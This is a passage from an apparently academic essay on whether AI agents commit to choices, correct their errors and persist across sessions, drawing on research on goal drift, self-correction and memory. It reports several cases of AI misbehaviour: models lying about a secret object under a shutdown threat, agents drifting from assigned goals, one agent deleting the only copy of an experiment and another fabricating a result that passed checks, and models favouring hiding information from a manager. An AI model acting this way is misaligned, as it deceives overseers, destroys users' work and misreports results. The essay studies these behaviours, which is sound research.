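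A choice might also show up in a model's internal activity before it appears in the text. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) studied models that had to answer from one of two conflicting documents. While a Qwen model was producing its answer, a probe could identify almost perfectly which document it was using. The signal was much weaker at the end of the prompt, before the answer began, so the model seems to have settled on a document mostly while answering.

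In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), researchers intervened on a model as it reasoned in writing. Just before it mentioned one candidate answer, they replaced its internal state at one layer with the state from just before it mentioned another. This often changed which candidate it mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they left the state alone. An internal state can therefore control the next few words without determining the final answer. In the rhyme experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a choice lasted longer, but only to the end of a line.

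### What changes when the model writes its choice down

Shkolnikov compared written and unwritten choices, using two recent open-weight models and a list of ten options. When the models had only been told to choose secretly, their later answers were spread across the ten. When the context stated that the secret choice was option 8, they gave option 8 a probability of about 99.9%. When the models sampled an option themselves and it was left in the text, they kept to it in about 99% of the continuations.

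If a model has no written choice to read, it can only work out what it favours from the conversation so far, and each new question can change the result.

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues had models secretly choose one of ten numbers, then asked after each turn, in a separate branch, which number they had chosen. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns, even though its decoder always took the most probable token. Letting models reason first made the changes more frequent in some cases and less frequent in others. Luo and colleagues concluded that the models' internal goals were shifting. Shkolnikov found similar changes when there was no written choice and almost none when there was one, which suggests that the models in the earlier study may have had no settled choice to begin with.

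Even a written choice may not hold under pressure. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) required models to restate their secret object in every reply, then copied the game into branches and asked about a different object in each. With no threat in the prompt, no model denied every object. When the prompt said the model would be shut down if it lost, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied them all in 27% of games and Qwen3-235B in 42%, while GPT-4o never did. Marioriyad and colleagues call this deception. The choice held if a model kept its object and lied about it, but not if it switched objects in each branch to avoid the question.

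### Goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied how models drift from their goals in long tasks by having four models from 2024 manage a simulated stock portfolio. The prompt told the model either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions, and no stock served both goals. Over 30 quarters, the model received news of successful rivals and emails from unhappy investors that favoured the other goal. None of the messages ordered it to change course. The drift score was

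$$\mathrm{GD}=\max(0,\ \phi_b-\phi_e)$$

where $\phi_b$ is the share of its budget that the model invested in line with its goal when there was no pressure, and $\phi_e$ is the share under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions. Telling the model to pursue only its assigned goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

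Arike and colleagues also told models to pursue profits temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of seeking profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell a few old ones.

The researchers found suggestive evidence that models copy patterns from their earlier behaviour. When they replaced the model's own replies in the profit-seeking phase with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. Distance from the original instructions doesn't seem to be the main cause of drift, because most models drifted much less when the researchers replaced that phase with an equally long message that repeated one token. If models do copy their earlier behaviour, their past actions influence later ones, but more like a habit than a commitment,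 because the models kept seeking profits after their reason for doing so had gone.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025. Apart from GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, the models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then had each model take over a portfolio after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently followed the stated goal.

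In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 quarters without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, though Sonnet usually switched when it could reason first. So a model can also stick to a goal for too long, and a low drift score under pressure doesn't show that the model will switch goals when it should.

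Drift may be harder to spot in real work than in these simulations. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as developing gradually through actions that each look reasonable, and warns that an agent may not carry out its plan. The repair agent, for example, might tidy a nearby function, update that function's tests and end up rewriting a file unrelated to late deliveries. The direction of the pressure can also matter. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents under competing pressures break some instructions much more readily than others.

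### Consistent preferences

A model can be consistent without having committed itself to anything. *Utility Engineering* (2025) examines whether a model's choices across many scenarios fit a single utility function, and finds that they fit better as models become more capable. A model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. A stricter condition covers gambles. If $L$ is a gamble that gives A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, then

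$$U(L)=p\,U(A)+(1-p)\,U(B)$$

If A is worth 10 and B is worth 2, a 50/50 gamble between them is worth 6, so the model should prefer it to a guaranteed outcome worth 5.

Such coherence could come from the weights, which fresh sessions share, so it isn't evidence that an early choice binds later ones. In Huang and colleagues' number game, GPT-4o said yes to seven in 60.5% of 200 separate runs, a fairly consistent preference even though no run was keeping to a choice made in another.

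A sceptic could add that coherent answers may reflect only coherent opinions in the training text. More capable models would presumably reproduce those opinions better, so the trend doesn't show that the models have values of their own.

Rewording the question is a more demanding test. Shkolnikov measured how strongly models in a trading scenario favoured hiding inside information from a manager. They favoured it more when the manager didn't already know, whether the question was framed positively or negatively, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the framing. For the Gemma model, the difference was 59 percentage points with a positive framing and 8 with a negative one. For the Qwen model, the figures were 25 and 1.

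### How strong the commitment is

Availability is the lowest of the three grades of commitment. A choice usually reaches it only if the model writes the choice down, because otherwise the model has no record to consult at later steps. The choice then stays available for as long as it remains in the context.

The evidence on whether a model's choices constrain its later behavior is more mixed. Models nearly always stick to a written choice when they have no reason to change it, and those from 2025 mostly resisted 30 quarters of pressure. But the researchers chose the goals in the drift experiments, so the models may have been following instructions rather than keeping to their own decisions. A better test would let a coding agent choose between two equally good fixes and then, halfway through the work, give it a weak reason to prefer the other.

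A model that owned its choices should treat them differently from choices that someone else had put in its record, but there is little sign that models do. In Shkolnikov's experiment, the models followed a choice that the experimenter had written for them about as reliably as one they had sampled themselves. When asked to explain a sampled choice, they gave reasons that fitted it, although those reasons may have played no part in the sampling. Several of the models that Menon and colleagues tested also continued another model's drift as if it set a precedent for them.

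### A fair comparison with people

People also drift from their goals, forget what they decided and invent reasons afterwards. If we still count them as agents, these failures can't by themselves show that a model isn't one. But the comparison has to give people and models similar resources.

Someone playing twenty questions can think of a lemon and silently remember it. A model whose hidden reasoning disappears after each turn is more like a series of people who each read the conversation, answer one question and leave. None of them has picked an object, so the last would have to make one up. They would do badly at Hangman too, however careful they were. This explanation makes the model's contradictions weaker evidence of poor reasoning, but it supports Shanahan and colleagues' claim that nobody had thought of an object.

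When a model's choice is written in its context, the fair comparison is with a person who has complete notes, and the model may have the advantage. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) reports that models score close to the maximum on memory tasks from human psychology, while people can typically hold only about four items in working memory. If a model drifts from a goal that is in its context, forgetting is a less plausible explanation than it would be for a person.

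To compare drift in models and people fairly, researchers would have to give people the same portfolio, written instructions and emails that the models received. Some would have to take over from a colleague who had been ignoring the goal. Arike et al. and Menon et al. tested only models, so we don't know how many people would sell everything their predecessor had bought.

A model's invented reasons for its choices are most like those of a person who tosses a coin to choose between two repairs, forgets the toss, and later gives a technical reason for the choice. We would doubt the person's explanation, but not that they carried out the repair.

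## Noticing and correcting errors within a session

An agent that sticks to its choices also has to recognise when one of them was a mistake. The repair agent seemed to do this when it abandoned its diagnosis at the eighteenth tool call. But a thermostat also corrects the temperature when it turns the heating on, so it matters what kind of correction the agent made.

### Four kinds of correction

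People use "error correction" for at least four different things:

- Feedback: a system responds in a fixed way to the gap between a reading and a setting, as a thermostat does.
- Repair after an outside signal: something outside the system, such as a failed test, shows that an attempt didn't work, and the system tries something else.
- Unprompted detection: the system finds its own mistake before anything outside points to it, as when a programmer rereads a line and spots a wrong minus sign.
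- Revision of the standard: the system changes what it counts as success, for instance by deciding that the tests check the wrong thing.

Each kind could satisfy some accounts of agency and not others:

| Correction | What it could satisfy | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Dennett's intentional stance, Dung's minimal goal-directedness | whether the system would adapt if its actions had different effects, as Kenton and colleagues require |
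| Repair after an outside signal | Kenton and colleagues' test, if the context is part of the system; Chai and Railton's learning from surprises, if an expectation changes | whether the system can judge its own work |
| Unprompted detection | Dung's intentionality, if the system revises its reasons | whether it takes the mistake as its own, as Keshet requires |
| Revision of the standard | Barandiaran and colleagues' normativity, if the new standard comes from the system's own organisation | whether the new standard is just another one it was given |

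Detecting errors without being prompted doesn't by itself make a system an agent. Error-correcting computer memory uses extra bits to find and repair a corrupted bit, but people don't generally consider it an agent. It matters more whether a system uses what it has found to choose its next steps.

### Whether models notice mistakes unprompted

Barandiaran and Almendros claim that language models "never 'realize' their mistake unless prompted to do so". They accept that a model can typically find errors in its earlier output when asked, but they think its failure to do so unasked shows that it has no norms of its own. They connect this failure to how a model produces each token from the ones before it. But this process also means that the model's earlier text is in its input at every step, so the model has a chance to notice a mistake as well as to build on it.

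If a prompt means a question from a user, the repair agent is a counterexample, because it ran the tests itself and read the result without anyone asking it to reconsider. If a failed test also counts as a prompt, the claim becomes that a model can't find a mistake using only its own text, which is harder to refute.

In 2023, the evidence mostly supported this stronger claim. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which models answered a question, reviewed their answer and then answered again, without outside feedback. On a sample of 200 school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right, its accuracy rose to 97.5%.

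A little arithmetic shows why a review can do harm. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta=(1-p)f-ps$$

where $p$ is the accuracy before the review, $f$ is the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and $s$ is the share of right answers that it spoils. If a model is right 95% of the time, fixing half its mistakes adds 2.5 percentage points, but spoiling just 3% of its right answers takes away 2.85. Stopping at the correct answer makes $s$ zero, so accuracy can only go up.

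The wording of the request also affected accuracy. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to report any serious problems, its accuracy fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round, but it fell only to 91.0% when they neutrally asked it to verify the answer. Some of the models' changes may therefore have been responses to a hint that something was wrong. The experiment also tested models only when they were asked to judge their answers, so it doesn't show whether they would check them unprompted.

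*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested reflection on questions that require combining several facts, and its results fit this arithmetic. On questions people had rated easy, asking a model to reflect helped only when most, but not all, of its candidate answers were wrong. On hard questions, reflection helped more consistently and did harm only when every candidate was already right.

### What reinforcement learning changed

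Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to teach models to correct themselves. Training on examples of successful corrections had little effect, partly because models learned to give a better first answer and then leave it almost unchanged. Their method, SCoRe, instead lets the model practise on its own attempts and adds a bonus to the reward for the second one:

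$$b=\alpha(r_2-r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The model gains $\alpha$ for fixing a wrong answer, loses $\alpha$ for spoiling a right one, and gets no bonus if the second answer is as right or wrong as the first. The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of maths problems:

| | Before training | After SCoRe |
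|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Second answer right | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 15.8% | 1.4% |

Before SCoRe training, the second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 percentage points, and afterwards it raised accuracy by 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, so the model mostly learned when to leave an answer alone. On a programming test with Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of answers that changed from wrong to right rose more clearly, from 7.9% to 15.2%. However, the model was told before every second attempt that there might be an error, so these results don't show that models look for mistakes unprompted.

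*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes better evidence from a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its developers rewarded it for correct final answers, programs that passed their tests, and the right format. They told it to reason before answering but didn't teach it to check its work. As training went on, it wrote longer answers, checked its steps, tried alternatives, and suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. Partway through an equation, one version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the beginning. The model's accuracy on a maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

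### Whether "wait" marks a real correction

A model could learn to write "wait" without learning to find mistakes. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models did after first reaching an answer to a maths problem. Over 90% of their further reflections left the answer unchanged or replaced it with an equivalent one, and generally fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The further reflections raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

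That gain is small, but it shows that models sometimes correct themselves unprompted. The 2% figure understates how well they do it, because many of the reflections followed answers that were already right. Kang and colleagues also didn't count corrections that a model made before its first answer, when it might catch a calculation error.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, did look inside the reasoning. In more than a million samples, about 6.3% contained a change of strategy, and those samples were usually less accurate. One explanation is that models change strategy more often on hard problems. But the changes didn't become reliably helpful even when the model was uncertain. When the researchers told uncertain models to reconsider, accuracy on one set of maths problems rose by 8.41 percentage points.

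This supports Barandiaran and Almendros more than anything in the DeepSeek results does, since the models did better when someone prompted them than when they changed course by themselves. But the models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, and most gained only a few points of accuracy from their training. The result may not hold for models that have had much more practice.

Reinforcement learning doesn't fully explain why models write "wait". *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a finding that signs of self-reflection were present before this training began, so a model may already have picked up the habit from text. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) measured how much each written step of reasoning affected the final answer. In Kimi-K2.6, a large recent model, over 30% of the steps on maths problems had almost no effect. A "wait" can therefore mark a real correction or have little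 to do with the answer, and the only way to tell is to change the step and see what happens to the answer.

### The same mistake from someone else

A model might miss its mistake because it doesn't know the right answer, or because it doesn't use what it knows. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) suggests the second reason is common. Models' reflections after an answer were mostly shallow, but getting them to reflect more thoroughly fixed 69.3% of the cases where self-correction had failed.

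Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this directly by putting the same error in two different places. In one version, the user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the error was in the model's own unfinished reply, and the model had to continue from there. Tsui then calculated a blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{error in the user's message})}$$

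A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when an error is in its own reply rather than the user's message. For example, a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 28% has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models that don't reason in text before answering. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this average by 89.3%.

Those models fit Barandiaran and Almendros's description quite well, because they could detect the mistake but needed a prompt, even if it was only a single word. Reasoning models often write that word themselves, and they had little or no blind spot. Qwen3-32B, which can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights, reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases with it off and 89.4% with it on, without being told that there was an error. So "never" is too strong, at least for planted errors.

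Tsui traces the blind spot to training data that contain few examples of anyone making a mistake and then correcting it. Fine-tuning one model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

The 64.5% figure doesn't measure how often models miss mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers planted the errors. When Tsui presented real mistakes that models had made and missed as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

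These results also bear on whether a model takes responsibility for its choices. Models are more lenient toward an error in their own reply, but they hadn't written the planted errors, so they were responding to where the text appeared. This resembles the bias of a person who overlooks mistakes in a report because it has their name on it, which is different from taking responsibility for the report.

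### Errors that breed errors

Correction matters more as tasks get longer. If a system gets each step right with probability $p$, never corrects a mistake and fails if it makes one, it can complete a task half the time only up to a length of

$$H=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

steps. With 98% accuracy per step, that is 34 steps, fewer than the forty tool calls in the repair. With 99%, it is 69. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to show how small gains in accuracy can greatly extend the tasks a model can complete. But it assumes that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely, and their experiments show that it can.

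In one experiment, researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. On every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning, and larger models could do a single step almost perfectly. The researchers then rewrote the record so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was on the hundredth turn. Even very large models that were nearly perfect with a correct record got worse. This is probably because models learn to continue text in the most probable way, and a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more probable.

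Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong. The score measured only whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the result doesn't show that the models corrected errors. Sinha and colleagues found that these models didn't refer back to their earlier answers in their reasoning, so they may have avoided repeating the errors without noticing them.

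The newest evidence comes from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of 2,518 runs on real tasks, in which agents repaired software, used a computer terminal or analysed biological data. The agents ran on models from several companies, including Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run. After that mistake, the agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake.

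A step was also about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Nobody planted these errors, so the figure doesn't show how much one mistake causes another. Several steps in a row can be wrong because they follow the same bad plan, or because that part of the task is hard.

Noticing a mistake and recovering from it turned out to be different abilities. Coding agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered because the environment gave them detailed feedback. Agents using a terminal were more likely to notice their mistakes but then got stuck. This suggests that much of a coding agent's apparent skill at self-correction depends on having good tests.

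Models also struggle to find other agents' mistakes. Rahman and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in a run. The best result was 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on terminal tasks. So when an agent misses its own mistake, leniency toward its own text probably isn't the only reason.

### The repair, step by step

The repair contained several kinds of correction, and they didn't all use the same standard:

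| Step | What happens | Whose standard applies |
|---|---|---|
| The tests fail at the eighteenth call | an outside signal | the user's tests |
| The agent gives up its diagnosis | a change of belief | standards of evidence learned in training |
| It restores the old date function | a repair of its own edit | training or standing instructions |
| It turns to the time-zone code | a change of method | the user's goal |
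| The tests pass and it stops | feedback | the user's tests |

A simple script could try a list of possible fixes until the tests passed. It would respond to the failure but not to the content of the output. The agent used the fact that the original function had returned correct dates to rule out a group of fixes at once. If this was a change of belief, it should also affect what the agent does elsewhere. For example, the agent should say no if asked whether another program needed a new date function, a question the script could not answer.

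The agent also restored the function, even though the test results didn't require it to, since the tests had failed in the same way before and after the rewrite. It seems to have applied a further standard, that a programmer shouldn't leave behind changes that serve no purpose.

Rahman and colleagues count a decision as an error only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time, so the diagnosis may not have been one. Suspecting the date function may have been reasonable before the eighteenth call. If so, the agent revised a reasonable belief that turned out to be false, as good programmers routinely do.

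The agent learned of its mistake from the test output, so it did not detect the mistake unprompted, although running the tests was a way of looking for mistakes.

### Borrowed standards

Barandiaran and Almendros object that a model's standards come from outside it, and this objection would stand even if models caught every mistake. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a good example, because an answer was a mistake by its developers' standard before it could be a mistake by the model's own.

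But people also learn standards from others and can still apply them on their own. A child who learns arithmetic from a teacher's marking can later find a mistake in a shopping bill without the teacher. Similarly, the developers gave DeepSeek-R1-Zero a standard for final answers but didn't specify how to check the steps leading to them. It learned ways of checking through practice and could use them on new problems.

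Accounts that ground norms in survival also require that success matter to the system. Experiments on error correction can't settle whether it does, because a model or a human mathematician could find every mistake in a proof without caring whether the proof is right.

People can also question the standards they receive. Suppose one of the scheduler's tests contains the wrong delivery date. An agent that treats the tests as final would break correct code to pass the faulty one. A better agent would tell the user that the test contradicts the program's purpose, which is to deliver on the right day. It would be judging one of the user's standards by another, but people also usually criticise a rule by appealing to something else they were taught.

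The agent's change to the test wouldn't be enough to show which kind of agent it is. It might change the date because the date is wrong, or because changing it is the quickest way to pass. Rahman and colleagues examined one run in which an agent had run out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, and another in which the agent made up a result instead of computing it. Both runs passed their checks, so there was nothing to correct by the standard the agents had been given.

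Sripada points out that a learner can't learn to change its own rewards. This limits what a model can correct, since a model in use can't revise the training that shaped it. Within a session, it could still refuse to treat a faulty test's result as final. We can't tell from the correction experiments how often models do this, because the researchers scored them against answers and tests they took to be right.

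## What counts as the agent, and what stored memory adds

According to premise (2), current AI systems carry nothing forward from a session. Whether that is true of the repair agent depends on whether we count the system as the model, the session or the product that runs them, because each has a different history.

In a 2025 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers asked the related question of what we talk to when we talk to language models. Simons Foundation's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the announcement of a talk with the same title, gives his answer that we talk to quasi-agents, virtual entities tied to the memory of a particular conversation. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it believes something, whether or not it has a mind. In a passage that *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) quotes, Chalmers admits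 that such states are "cheap", since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has them. So his account can help identify which entity might be an agent, but it can't establish whether that entity is one.

### The model, the hardware and the conversation

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the candidates that Chalmers considered. One is the model itself, meaning its weights and network design. Chalmers rejects it because it is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. It also does nothing until a machine runs it. Another candidate is the machine, but a service may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may work on many conversations at once.

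This leaves the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever machines do the computing. Chalmers prefers a slightly broader option, the thread, because some services switch models partway through a conversation. A thread is a series of instances, each taking over the conversation's history from the one before. If a cheaper model had taken over the repair at the twentieth tool call, the thread would have continued.

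Beckmann and Butlin think a virtual instance doesn't survive a change of model. A model can't use another model's cached intermediate results, so it has to reread the whole text and compute its own. Suppose Claude 3.5 Haiku has written "His hunger" and is on course to end the line with "rabbit" when a different model takes over. The new model has only the words, and may well end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin would say that the conversation had hosted two minds, one after the other. They think the virtual instance can survive a move to another server if the model stays the same, because the model rebuilds almost exactly the same internal states there.

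The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these candidates. Beckmann and Butlin report his argument that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, which is too little for anything to persist. They reply that much more connects the steps. When Llama 3 70B predicts the token after a hundred others, it draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. The quantity proves little by itself, but it helps their case that some of this information, like the coming rhyme, directs what the model writes next.

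The transcript matters more to the repair than they allow. The agent had written down its plan, its diagnosis and the reason for dropping it, so a second model could have taken over at the twentieth call. The switch would have lost only the first model's unwritten inclinations, and the guessing-game experiments suggest that such inclinations are often unstable. So even if a thread is a poor candidate for a single mind, it may still be a reasonable candidate for whatever carried out the repair.

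### The character

A model also presents a character, usually a helpful assistant. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable profile of dispositions that we can interpret as a character with fairly coherent beliefs, values and traits. They argue that some personas have a basis in the model's internal activity. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files. The model then named Hitler when asked whom it would invite to dinner. Beckmann and Butlin attribute this to an "evil" direction that already existed in the model's activity and affects its behaviour in almost every context. They say the training strengthened it.

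According to a result they attribute to Gilg and colleagues, a direction in the model's internal activity tracks how much the model prefers a task. In the default assistant, activity along this direction is strong for creative writing and weak for composing a phishing email, but it becomes strong for phishing when the model adopts the evil persona. These goals seem to belong to the persona more than to the weights, which can support both personas. This matters for agency if having goals is part of being an agent.

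A character's manner and values return in every session because training put them there, but its experiences don't. Tomorrow's assistant will be as polite as today's but will know nothing about the scheduler. Some philosophers, whom Keeling and Street (2026) call "illusionists", hold that characters are only projections in the user's mind. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* adds that a user can reverse a character's apparent beliefs with a single instruction to play a villain. That is a good reason to doubt the depth of a character's values, but a user could also reverse what a coding agent does by rewriting its task, and the agent would then pursue the new task competently.

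### The configured system

Engineers tend to draw the boundary more widely. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* takes its unit of analysis to be

$$S=(M,H,E,U)$$

where $M$ is the model, $H$ is the harness with its memory and permissions, $E$ is the environment, and $U$ is the person or institution that delegates the work. It treats agency as a property of the model, harness and environment together, acting under authority that $U$ grants. Research on coding agents supports including the harness, since a better set of commands can improve results without any change to the weights. But a boundary that includes the environment makes the scheduler part of the system that repaired it, so the table uses only the model, the harness and any store of notes.

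| Candidate | Its own past | What it can do | Does it carry anything forward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | training | nothing until a machine runs them | no, they stay the same |
| One session | everything since the prompt | plan, run tools, correct itself | no, because it ends |
| Character | traits from training, events from this session | whatever the session does in its name | traits return, events don't |
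| Model and harness without a store | training and many sessions it has no record of | the same work, session after session | no |
| Model and harness with a store | training and whatever the store keeps | the same, and resume earlier work | yes |

If the agent is a single session, premise (2) is trivially true, because a session carries nothing past its end. An animal carries nothing past its death either, and premise (1) would require a history across many sessions from something that can exist for only one. The main argument is more interesting if the agent is the model and harness without a store, because that system lasts from one job to the next and could have kept a record of them but doesn't. If the agent includes a store, premise (2) is false.

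### Whether the choice of boundary is arbitrary

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgment about agency depends on choices like this one. They start from the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues and split it into four conditions. To apply each condition, an observer first has to settle something:

- Individuality needs a boundary. A person using a stick can count as one system with the stick or without it.
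- Being the source of an action needs a set of causal variables. With one reasonable set, Kenton and colleagues' method finds an agent, and with another it doesn't.
- Having a goal needs a rule for which goals count. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees fits the goal "output 20 degrees" perfectly.
- Adapting needs a standard for what counts as a change. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any difference in output counts, and isn't if only a change in the rule counts.

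Abel and colleagues call this set of four choices a reference frame and conclude that a system has agency only relative to one. The repair agent's weights are fixed but its behaviour changes, so it adapts in one frame and not in another.

Abel and colleagues also call these choices arbitrary, but it doesn't follow that anyone can make the repair agent an agent, or stop it being one, by picking a frame. Speed depends on a frame too. A passenger walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, but everyone who measures from the track gets the same answer. Frame-dependence is a bigger problem for agency than for speed, because physicists have exact rules for converting between frames, while Abel and colleagues haven't yet defined their frames mathematically and leave open which principles for choosing one are defensible.

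They mention one candidate principle, which is to prefer the frame that predicts or explains the most. This already rules out a lot, such as treating a rock as an agent whose goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock. The rock's behavior fits that goal, but attributing the goal to it predicts nothing that physics doesn't. For the repair, a frame that covers a single forward pass leaves out the change of plan, which only shows up across several steps. A frame that covers the whole company doesn't identify what restored the date function. A session or a thread explains the repair better than either. For a question about who should pay for a failed delivery, the company might be the better choice.

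Whatever we count as the possible agent, we have to keep it the same throughout the argument. Someone who looks only at a session to show that nothing carries forward, and then concludes that a product with stored notes isn't an agent, has switched from the session to the product.

### Agency that people grant

Timaite and Castelle argue that agency isn't inside any boundary, so looking for the right one is a mistake. They want researchers to study when people start treating something as an agent. Anthropologists can observe this in some languages, including Samoan, where grammar can give clues to whether a speaker regards someone as an agent. Legal decisions also provide evidence, such as California's decisions to grant and withdraw permission for self-driving cars to operate. On this view, agency consists in such decisions.

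Timaite and Castelle tie agency to accountability, which most definitions in this debate treat as a separate question. They suggest asking users whether they would blame or praise an AI system, whether it can answer for what it did, and whether they would accept a gift from it and feel obliged to give something back. They expect these questions to sound absurd when asked about current systems. Blame in particular seems pointless to them because present models cannot learn continually.

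Their approach explains well why two people can watch the same coding agent and disagree about whether it is an agent. It is less convincing as an account of what agency is, because people can be wrong when they attribute agency to something. A village that puts a pig on trial treats the pig as accountable, but we can still ask what the pig understood. Their point about blame depends on how the system works as well as on social practice. If a harness saves the note "check the time zones before the date function", then telling the agent off might change what it does next week.

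### How a stored note reaches a new session

Suppose the repair agent had such a store. Persistent memory usually works in four steps:

1. Writing: near the end of the session, the model or another program writes a note, such as "Late deliveries came from the time-zone conversion. The date function was correct."
2. Organising: the software saves the note with a date and a project name, and may merge it with older notes or replace several notes with a summary.
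3. Retrieving: when a new session begins, or when the model asks, the software looks for notes that bear on the task.
4. Placing: the harness copies the chosen notes into the context, where the model reads them like any other text.

Small stores can skip the search and load everything. Larger ones often turn each note and each request into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software then ranks the notes by

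$$\text{similarity}(q,m)=\frac{q\cdot m}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}$$

where $q$ is the vector for the request and $m$ is the vector for a note. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If "parcels are late again" becomes (0.8, 0.6) and the note about time zones is (0.6, 0.8), their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A note about the user's favourite colour scheme, at (−0.6, 0.8), scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so the software leaves it out.

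Products already use simple versions of this. OpenAI gave ChatGPT saved notes about its users in 2024, and in 2025 let it draw on their past conversations too. Claude Code and Codex read a file of project instructions when a session starts, and a person or the model can add to it. With Anthropic's memory tool, the model outputs commands to create, read, change or delete files, and the developer's software carries them out.

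A stored note affects a model's answer only if it is retrieved. Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, gives the example of a user who mentions a food allergy in one session and asks for help with meals four sessions later. The allergy may be stored, but if the search doesn't return it, the model plans the meal without taking it into account. Natangelo describes product memory as notes that software replays into the prompt, and denies that this amounts to retaining anything. But people also fail to recall facts when they need them, and we don't usually conclude that they never retained those facts.

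### Facts, skills, tasks and permissions

"It has memory" can mean several things. *Always-On Agents*, a survey based on 435 works, describes how each kind of stored state can go wrong. Applied to the scheduler, the differences look like this:

| What the system keeps | Example | What it affects later | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | the date function was correct in March | where the agent looks first | somebody has since changed the function |
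| Skill | a script that tests a delivery in every time zone | how it works | the agent reuses the script where it doesn't fit |
| Unfinished task | two of five conversions fixed | what it does next | the user has dropped the project |
| Permission | access to the live scheduler | what it is able to do | the access outlasts the user's intention |

Kinds of stored memory differ in how much they contribute to a history of the system's own choices. A person grants a permission, and a fact might come from a manual, so a product could store a thousand facts about its user and still have no such history. A skill that the agent worked out through trial and error is closer to what Räz and Dretske ask for. The record of an unfinished task is closest to a plan in Bratman's sense, because it can settle what a later session does without a fresh decision. For example, one line about a half-finished repair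 could let a system carry out next week what it decided today.

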